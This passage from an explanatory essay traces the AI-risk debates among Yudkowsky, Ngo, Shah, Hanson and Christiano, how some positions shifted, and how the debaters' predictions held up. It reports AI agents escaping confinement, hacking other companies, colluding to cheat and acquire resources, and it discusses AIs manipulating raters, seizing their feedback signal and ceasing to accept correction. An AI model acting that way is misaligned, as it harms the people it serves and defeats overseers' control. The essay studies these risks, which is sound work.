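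Ngo and Yudkowsky did find one sharp difference. Ngo expected AI to be better at research than a dull human before it was generally intelligent, while Yudkowsky suspected that AI without general intelligence wouldn't manage even that. When they stopped for a break, Soares said that Ngo seemed to have learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's model, but Ngo wasn't sure he had learned much.

### Shah asks why Yudkowsky is so confident

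Shah started much closer to Yudkowsky than Ngo did. He agreed that plans powerful enough to change the world need consequentialist reasoning, that developers will build systems that make such plans, and that this is frightening. But he thought partial safety measures might keep working up to the level of intelligence an AI would need to perform a pivotal act. He also thought that the AI's goal might turn out well enough without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks.

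For a day they talked past each other about corrigibility. Yudkowsky said he had introduced the word for whatever properties stop an AI from wanting to kill you after you have built it slightly wrong, such as letting you shut it down. He thought that if an AI were trained on easy, safe tasks, its abilities would carry over to dangerous tasks but its corrigibility would not. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the AI doesn't know what people want and learns it from their behaviour. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible steps. Yudkowsky replied that it does so only because people are evidence about its real target. Once it has learned enough, he argued, it stops listening, and if its designers gave it a faulty way of interpreting the evidence, nobody can correct it.

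After thousands of words of debate, Shah accepted that this design was not corrigible in Yudkowsky's sense and claimed only that a powerful AI could coherently aim to learn what is good. Ngo said, "I think we all agree on this point", and Yudkowsky said he would have noticed in 2001 if it were false.

Shortly before they reached this agreement, Soares had asked Shah to describe what was still hard in a way that Soares or Yudkowsky would accept. Shah wrote that the hard part was getting an AI to care about the right goal at all, because nobody can train directly on that goal, and even if they could, the AI might learn to pursue something that matched it only during training. Soares called this "passable" but said it left out that the AI tends to kill you if you get it wrong on the first real try. Participants in these debates rarely described the other side's view in a way that side accepted,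 as Shah did here.

The argument didn't persuade Shah, who could follow each step but didn't see why the conclusion was so certain. He repeatedly agreed that people would have to solve a given problem to guarantee safety, but not that they were almost certainly dead without a solution. He described Yudkowsky and Soares, in deliberately uncharitable terms, as assuming that the worst would happen unless someone had an ironclad argument that it wouldn't.

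Yudkowsky answered by comparing alignment to rocketry, where engineers' mistakes make a rocket explode rather than return from orbit with fewer scratches than they expected. He said that people's expected case is usually about as rosy as their best case, and that reality tends to be worse than their worst case, so a well-calibrated person should be pessimistic enough that good surprises come as often as bad ones. He thought most researchers would become pessimists after a few failures, as founders of failed companies do, except that here the failure would kill everyone. Shah offered to bet on whether researchers would lose heart as their ideas failed, but withdrew the offer when he realized that the failure Yudkowsky meant was the end of the world. Soares suggested that optimists would reply that they didn't find it obvious that alignment was like rocketry, since many things do work out easily.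 The analogy is a good reason to distrust any particular alignment plan, but it isn't enough by itself to justify moving from "this will probably go wrong" to near-certainty.

Shah thought the crux might lie in Yudkowsky's phrase about having to succeed on the first try. In one sense the phrase is plainly true, because you don't get a second attempt if the first AI you can't control is misaligned. But it could also mean that you learn almost nothing about that attempt from work on weaker, controllable systems, and Shah mostly disagreed with this. Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers at Dartmouth in the 1950s who hoped to make great progress on AI in a summer learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI.

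### Surface features and underlying mechanisms

Yudkowsky thought other people were more hopeful than he was because they described future AI in abstract terms whose meaning could change halfway through an argument. For example, when asked how powerful "an AGI that just helps humans" is, the optimist pictures it handing over recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, he pictures it giving a mathematician a hint.

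Shah didn't think he was guilty of this, and said he had the same trouble with stories of doom. He understood how a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but not how people would come to build a misaligned one. He gave examples of AI assistance, such as a system that labels the parts of a neural network in words people understand, or one that searches for inputs on which another AI misbehaves. Yudkowsky had thought of similar schemes, but he expected better tools to give researchers stronger evidence that their AI planned to kill them and no way to change its plans. Shah said that vagueness was therefore not the crux of their disagreement.

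On 13 November Shah offered judged debate as one way for a person with AI help to supervise an AI. Two copies of a model would argue first about mathematics and questions of fact, then about questions like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and finally about what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what happens when each AI tells the judge that the other's plan is murderous. Shah answered that if the training generalised perfectly, the plan should be supported by a large tree of arguments that people could follow. Yudkowsky did not believe development would get that far. He thought models trained only on text would still be poor at engineering when some other kind of system ended the world. Shah agreed that his simple version couldn't compete, and they moved on without settling how a judge would tell which accusation was true.

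Yudkowsky and Shah then discussed what a text model would need to predict scientific writing well. Yudkowsky argued that it would have to do science internally, and that people do science by pursuing goals, such as removing the errors from a hypothesis. Shah agreed that a model capable enough to count as AGI would do something similar. But he said that scientists don't normally try to conquer the world for the sake of better science, and asked where the bad final goal came from. Yudkowsky compared alignment optimists to alchemists who hope for a single metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like flesh. The alchemists can hope for any combination of properties as long as they don't know what produces each one. He thought the critical insight was that "any consistent reasonable story about underlying mechanisms" will be less hopeful than a free combination of desirable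 features.

Shah said he did not understand why this should hold for every consistent story. Part of this is nearly a truism, because if you choose the best value of every feature separately, no consistent story can beat the result, and most will do worse. But someone who combines the worst features without checking that they fit will likewise be too pessimistic, and a consistent account of the mechanism should then make them more optimistic. Yudkowsky's rule counts against optimists only if they combine features without checking that they fit, and Shah denied that he was doing this. He was reasoning from what training selects for, and he thought the crux might be whether such arguments are more or less trustworthy than arguments about a system's internal workings.

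He also thought that Yudkowsky's answers were circular. Whenever he asked why the AI would have a bad goal, Yudkowsky described what a capable AI would do if it had one. He could think of better arguments, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, and asked whether Yudkowsky had these in mind.

Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he replied later because he was unhappy to leave such a major question open. He argued first that training on one objective produces a mind whose goals merely fit that objective in the training environment. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans also pursue other goals, such as building Moon rockets. His second argument was that human feedback contains systematic errors. An AI that learned perfectly what produces high ratings would learn that it can raise them by manipulating the raters or taking control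 of the signal. Their published discussion ends there, without a reply from Shah.

### What the participants took away

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mostly about consequentialism, but a side discussion about governments was more persuasive. Yudkowsky thought it politically absurd that countries could ban AI as easily as they had banned chemical weapons. Shulman agreed, since chemical weapons had been of little military use, but he pointed out that all the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain, which depended on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Yudkowsky said that this had changed his mind somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. Within two hours they also agreed that the world could not replace ASML in two years but could in ten. By the end of his document, Ngo was less optimistic about AI governance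 and rated the risk from AI higher than he had at the start, although he found the case about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

Ngo said in a closing comment that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way to Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the difficulty of coordination. The comment is dated 12 November 2021, and MIRI published it with the last log the following February. Ngo thought that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had held the discussion back, as they had in the foom debate. These differences were hard to pin down, let alone resolve, and he thought more debate would probably run into them again. He suggested that people instead try to inhabit Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to rederive its conclusions, and then look for new explanations that would yield clearer cruxes. That would be demanding for someone who suspects the view is mistaken,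 but they would not have to rely on Yudkowsky, who had difficulty explaining it.

The logs also show a difference in method that argument could not have resolved. Yudkowsky usually reasoned from his "mainline", the course of events he most expected, and asked the others to name a specific point where events would go differently. Ngo and Shah kept a range of possibilities open without favouring one, which looked to Yudkowsky like a refusal to be concrete. They could not see how one scenario, however detailed, justified so much confidence.

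Christiano described the common ground most fully in June 2022, in a list called "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems might arrive soon and without a consensus that they were dangerous, and that much existing alignment work misses the key difficulties. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but his first disagreement, which Shah had also identified, was that they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow, and that none of these steps would have to be decisive on its own.

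## Exchanges in which positions moved

Ngo moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky in 2021, and few other participants reported moving even that far. Some people in related exchanges moved further, or found that they agreed more than they had thought. These cases are few and not a random sample, since we know of them only because somebody wrote about them, and people seldom write about keeping the view they already had. They give some idea of what changed people's minds, but they can't show how often argument does so.

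### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later helped run Open Philanthropy. He first heard Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007 and took the subject seriously from the start. In 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the topic. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of a donor's money.

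In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with goals it believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that those goals were safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, reasoning that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or rest on a faulty definition of security.

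Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and leaves the decision to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, that AGI probably could too, and that a tool-AGI might help people solve the safety problem. Ngo defended a related idea against Yudkowsky in 2021.

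Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded much of it. He said some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and the rest, including the tool argument, were incorrect but had not yet been answered in clear writing. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky published replies later that year, and Karnofsky answered them in the comments.

By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to see the alignment problem as a real risk, and in 2016 he argued that it was an outstanding cause for philanthropy. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) announced the change, and a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains it. He changed his mind most about what the silence of experts meant. In 2012 he assumed that any important topic has a community of experts, and that if they did not endorse MIRI's arguments,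 they probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular counterargument.

The biggest shift came with the reception of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference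 in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden objections. He had learned more about what the experts thought, while the argument for the risk had stayed much the same.

Later AI research also changed Karnofsky's answer to a question that the 2012 exchange had identified as important to him. He had known in 2012 that agents might turn out easier to build than tools, and that it might be hard to see how an AI reaches its conclusions, but he had thought both unlikely. The rise of deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, made both seem more plausible.

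His views also shifted as he got to know the effective altruism community, from which he had first heard these ideas. He came to think better of its members and became readier to assume that they had thought their arguments through. MIRI also fixed some of the management problems he had criticised. He may simply have absorbed the opinions of his new friends, and his account can't rule this out, since he reports only in hindsight what he would have predicted about the book. But he had already written in June 2014 that the lack of work on AI risk probably did not reflect justified confidence that none was needed.

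Karnofsky adopted only part of MIRI's view. He still saw some promise in tools, and he did not include his first objection, that even a carefully checked plan for a safe superintelligence would probably fail, in his list of what had changed. For a time, he had also mistakenly thought the main disagreement was over whether even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, because many of MIRI's supporters told him it would. MIRI itself rejected that argument.

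### The joint statement of 2025

In April 2025 two groups of writers published opposing accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. The two groups still disagreed after further argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, attacked six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor devoted part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to explaining why a middle ground was hard to find.

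That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by CSET, a Washington research centre. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which he and the five others revised until it represented all their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

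The six agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", by which they meant systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but that nothing would be normal if it arrived within a decade. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

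They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control anything critical. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments that could detect a company's AI rapidly improving itself in secret.

The statement did not resolve the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, and think AI can reach strong AGI only through slow contact with the real world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think AI research will more likely than not be automated and lead to superintelligence within about a decade. The two sides also disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment helps but other controls can provide much of the protection, whereas the *AI 2027* group expects those controls to fail as AI becomes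 superhuman.

Little of this agreement came from people changing their minds, because the statement mostly records views that already overlapped. The one measured shift was in the year by which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen each gave strong AGI an even chance of arriving. Between April and November, Kokotajlo moved his date from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. This brought the three somewhat closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the three attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

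The same kind of overlap had made it hard for Christiano and Yudkowsky to find a bet in 2021, but the 2025 group published it as common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. The six said they were working on measurements that could show early which of the two futures was coming.

### After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

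Yudkowsky and Soares took their argument to the general public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller, and its admirers included the comedian Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Their praise is weak evidence that the book changed their minds, and Bengio had already warned about the danger before it came out.

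A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the events since. AI agents at OpenAI had begun breaking out of their confines in May 2026, and by July they were hacking other companies. Over the summer, groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

These events seem to have changed more minds than any exchange of arguments did. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the incidents and faster progress led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing AI development soon. It links to statements by Kokotajlo, Christiano, Pachocki and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. This shift brought several people nearer to what Yudkowsky wanted done, but it doesn't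 show that they share his near-certainty of disaster, since even a 20% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to slow down. Cotra also warns that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so people who agree on slowing down may still disagree about when it would be safe to speed up.

The incidents also show that a forecast can be unreliable even when the participants agree on it. The 2025 group had agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. That already looked doubtful nine months later.

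In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine of Anthropic's decisions that he thought conflicted with its claims to put safety first. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of them better, including a letter to Congress about Claude hacking people. He called four others ordinary business and defended the remaining two, including the decision to drop a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. He still supported Anthropic's basic strategy of staying at the frontier to raise standards for the whole industry. Similarly, Muehlhauser in 2012 readily admitted poor management and unclear writing but did not concede that the institute's central argument was wrong.

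### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

An outside group reviewing a company's risk report addresses a far narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how likely its current models are to cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

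On 20 October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

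This agreement may not last, because METR's main reason for it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's case also depends on its safeguards and its tests for misalignment, which it could still cite then. So the two could disagree about a later report even if neither had changed its mind.

For this review, METR had access only to Anthropic's internal report, which was more detailed than the public one. METR thought worse of the company's monitoring because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. However, outsiders never see a review that a company has vetoed.

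METR had much more access for the work it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with more data, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so other people can't check which interpretation is better.

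Reviews of this kind at least give the author a text to revise. In an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed a risk report that Anthropic had dated 11 February. METR then reviewed the version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it.

### How these cases differ from the deadlocks

| Case | Who moved | How far | Period | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
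| Karnofsky and MIRI | Karnofsky, and MIRI on its management | From declining to recommend MIRI to calling AI risk an outstanding cause | 2012 to 2016 | Experts' reactions, progress in machine learning, acquaintance |
| Joint statement | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Expected dates for strong AGI moved back by two to four years | April to November 2025 | Events and a better model |
| Calls to slow down | Several researchers and company leaders | Towards slowing development soon | Mid-2026 | Incidents and faster progress |
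| METR's October review | Neither side, on the published record | They agreed on low risk but not on the reasons | August to October 2026 | Limited capabilities of the models |

Narrow questions also helped the two sides agree in the older debates. Yudkowsky conceded a point on EfficientZero and agreed with Ngo on how soon the world could replace ASML, but neither did much to settle the larger dispute. Questions about the near future are easier to agree on, partly because they leave out the later period, where the two sides' expectations differ.

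Writing a document together probably also helped by preventing misunderstandings. Everyone who signs has to accept the wording, so nobody can keep attacking a position the other side doesn't hold. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 discussions on misunderstandings of that kind.

Karnofsky moved further than anyone else in the table without any of these advantages. His question was broad, its answer was decades away, and he and MIRI wrote nothing together. But he believed that experts had good objections they were keeping to themselves, and events could contradict that belief within a few years. He also had several years away from the original exchange to find out, and he learned mostly from people who had taken no part in it.

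## How the debaters' predictions fared

Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he had held a belief that events could contradict within a few years. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano also made predictions, often in passing, about what would happen before anyone built a superintelligence. People can now check some of these predictions, though they don't always agree on the results.

### Scoring the foom debate

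In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the LessWrong author 1a3orn (2023) searched the 700-page book of the debate for predictions that could now be checked against strong evidence. Using a single text made it harder to select only flattering or embarrassing remarks. 1a3orn mostly used claims that appear in several places, and gave each point to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened. Hanson and Yudkowsky had put few probabilities on these claims, so 1a3orn had to judge how surprised each side would have been.

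| Question | Yudkowsky's answer | Point goes to | Difficulty of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yudkowsky | Easy |
| Will AI come before brain emulations? | Yes | Yudkowsky, by a little | Easy |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Hanson | Easy |
| Do improvements to one AI project help the others much? | No | Hanson | Easy |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | Hanson | Easy |
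| Is human knowledge unimportant, given the right architecture? | Yes | Hanson, if language models are the best guide | Hard |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | Depends on the reading | Hard |
| Do simple architectures generalise widely? | Probably not stated in the debate | Nobody | Hard |

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its hand-entered knowledge, but modern language models do not use it. Their predictions about brain emulations count for little because both men had said they were very unsure of the dates.

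Hanson predicted best where he relied on ordinary economics. He argued that new technologies start out in many forms and then settle on one, which makes sharing easier. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs built by the same programmers would store what they learned about an apple in incompatible forms. AI designs in 2008 were as varied as Yudkowsky said, but most of the field has since adopted neural networks, largely of a single type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers now helps with speech, images and text.

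1a3orn concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Hanson's rule of relying on abstractions that have already made good predictions also held up well. But five easy items are a small sample, and two of Hanson's points, on exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements, both follow from his forecast that designs would standardise, so the debaters are tied if those two count as one.

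Readers disagreed even about predictions that seemed easy to judge. In the comments under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader thought Yudkowsky had been right about whether AI systems would exchange knowledge, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Researchers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but generally only if both started from the same point. Others replied that people routinely attach language models to vision models, and that hobbyists train small models on GPT-4's answers. The two sides largely agreed about what engineers do, but disagreed about whether it was the kind of sharing Hanson and Yudkowsky had meant.

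Another reader thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work, since he had expected AI to need a lot of separate engineering for each skill. If so, it is odd to count deep learning's success in his favor. One reviewer suggested that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about how it turned out after its date has passed.

Some predictions were hard to score because readers could not find a record of them. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had argued, in his debate with Hanson, that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He added that GPT-3 had since generalised even more widely, with a simpler design, than he had expected. 1a3orn searched the book of the Hanson debate for "car" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky did write there that a human-level AI would be able to work in many domains, but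 that claim does not cover how simple its design would be.

### Compute against algorithms

The item on computing power matters most for foom. If better algorithms are enough, an AI in a basement could improve itself overnight. If the AI also needs far more hardware, it has to buy, steal or build that hardware, which takes time and may attract attention.

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter more than hardware. He roughly estimated that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The following year, AlexNet, an image-recognition network run on graphics chips, started the boom in deep learning. According to 1a3orn, training compute then doubled every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky later said that researchers used so much compute because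 they weren't clever enough to manage with less. This may be true, but nothing that human researchers achieve with large computers could be evidence against it.

Evidence since 2023 fits Yudkowsky's predictions better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assigned each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and assumed that the gap between the two determines the score. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used data on training compute to distinguish gains due to better software from gains due to bigger training runs. They estimate that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability.

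If training compute were still quadrupling every year, as it did in the 2010s, a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms would bring the combined effect to that of 24 times more compute each year. That is about 4.6 doublings, of which algorithms would supply 2.6, or 56%. *My picture of the present in AI*, an assessment from 2026, estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year, for matching a level of ability that somebody has already reached. A reader objected that this result depends on including a few models whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

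Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

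Yudkowsky now looks right that better algorithms would be the larger source of progress, at least in recent years, but he still looks wrong that AI could do without huge amounts of compute. A desktop computer that was fast for 2008, performing 10^11 operations a second, would need about 30 million years to perform 10^26 operations. His estimate was for running a mind, which takes much less compute than training one, and one of 1a3orn's readers pointed out that small language models already run on laptops. But those models were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning as a person does.

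Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute may also be a mistake. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the thesis that a handful of methods account for most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models and help mainly in large training runs. For example, a new method might halve the compute needed for a tiny model but cut it a thousandfold for a huge one. If the thesis is right, Yudkowsky was right that a few insights matter a lot, and Hanson was right that they need plenty of hardware to work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes it somewhat harder for AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone. He guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show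 it.

### How close the leading laboratories are

Hanson's most important forecast was that no project would get far ahead of the rest. In late 2025 the ten best models came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and were within about 0.2 points of each other on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so the gap between the first and the tenth was at most four or five months of progress. The lead also changed hands quickly. In a list of record-setting models by the research group Epoch AI, Google DeepMind took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it on 16 April.

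Anthropic has since taken the lead. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its speedup.

Anthropic's acceleration is the closest thing yet to the feedback that Yudkowsky described. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the true share is below half after accounting for the extra computers Anthropic would have given its researchers. nostalgebraist asks whether the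 acceleration was simply the gain from reasoning models, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, what looks like the start of a local explosion would be an example of methods spreading between competitors, as Hanson expected.

Hanson's forecast has held up better so far. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry, and AI is now a very large industry. But he expected the decisive lead to open up during a foom, or rapid self-improvement by AI, which hasn't happened. A lead of a few months would matter more if each month brought far more progress. The laboratories are currently close together, which is good evidence against the prediction that one project would be far ahead by now, but weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

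### AlphaGo Zero

Long before anyone scored the debate, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that a new Go program favoured his side. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games, and was simpler than its predecessor, using one neural network instead of two. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to hold back rapid gains in AI, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky also argued that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying components from specialist firms.

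Hanson denied that AlphaGo Zero was much evidence either way. He had never ruled out the discovery of more tools that were both simple and powerful. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data far better than people can, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of that kind. He was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought broad systems would need complicated combinations of many tools, and that the best evidence would be how complex such systems turned out to be. After the original AlphaGo, he had asked for a dataset of software projects to see whether some class of AI programs advanced in bigger and more general jumps than other software.

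A reader of Hanson's reply suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if many years of data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have since partly met this test, because developers got a wide range of abilities by enlarging a fairly simple network. But they also trained those networks on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, which is less orderly than Go, needed human games to begin its training.

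In his essay on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky said he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress because "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson. He made the same point in 2021, after the success of GPT-3. If there is only one spectrum, he was closer than Hanson, though also wrong. But the outcome went further than he expected on simple designs and towards Hanson's view on compute and human knowledge, so who was closer depends largely on which spectrum is used. Yudkowsky also said that if AI can become very capable just by growing larger, it might stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while before any foom starts, which slightly helps the gradualists' case.

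### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided some of these problems by writing down numbers. They spent much of their 2021 debate looking for something to bet on, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in it. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. He specified that his figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, because he had noticed that an existing challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest.

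In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own.

The score is based on the probabilities the two men gave to the actual outcome. The winner gets one bit of credit if his probability was twice the loser's. In general, the credit is the base-2 logarithm of the winner's probability divided by the loser's.

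| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Yudkowsky's model therefore gained one bit of evidence over Christiano's, so anyone who had trusted the two equally could now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1. Christiano originally included this ratio in the main text of his post, but moved it to a footnote when a reader objected that 1.05 to 1 was more reasonable, since each man had spent only a few hours on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be fair not to update much.

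Observers could not have learned much from the bet. If Yudkowsky's 16% was the right probability, the expected evidence in his favor was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, the expected evidence in his favor was about 0.04 bits. Moving an observer from even odds to 10 to 1 takes 3.3 bits, which would require about 70 or 80 independent bets of this kind on average. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets.

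He also explained in advance how the result would change his views. A gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But it would be weak evidence about the deeper dispute, because he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems. The field also had hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it, so a jump there would not contradict his view that progress is smooth where many people compete.

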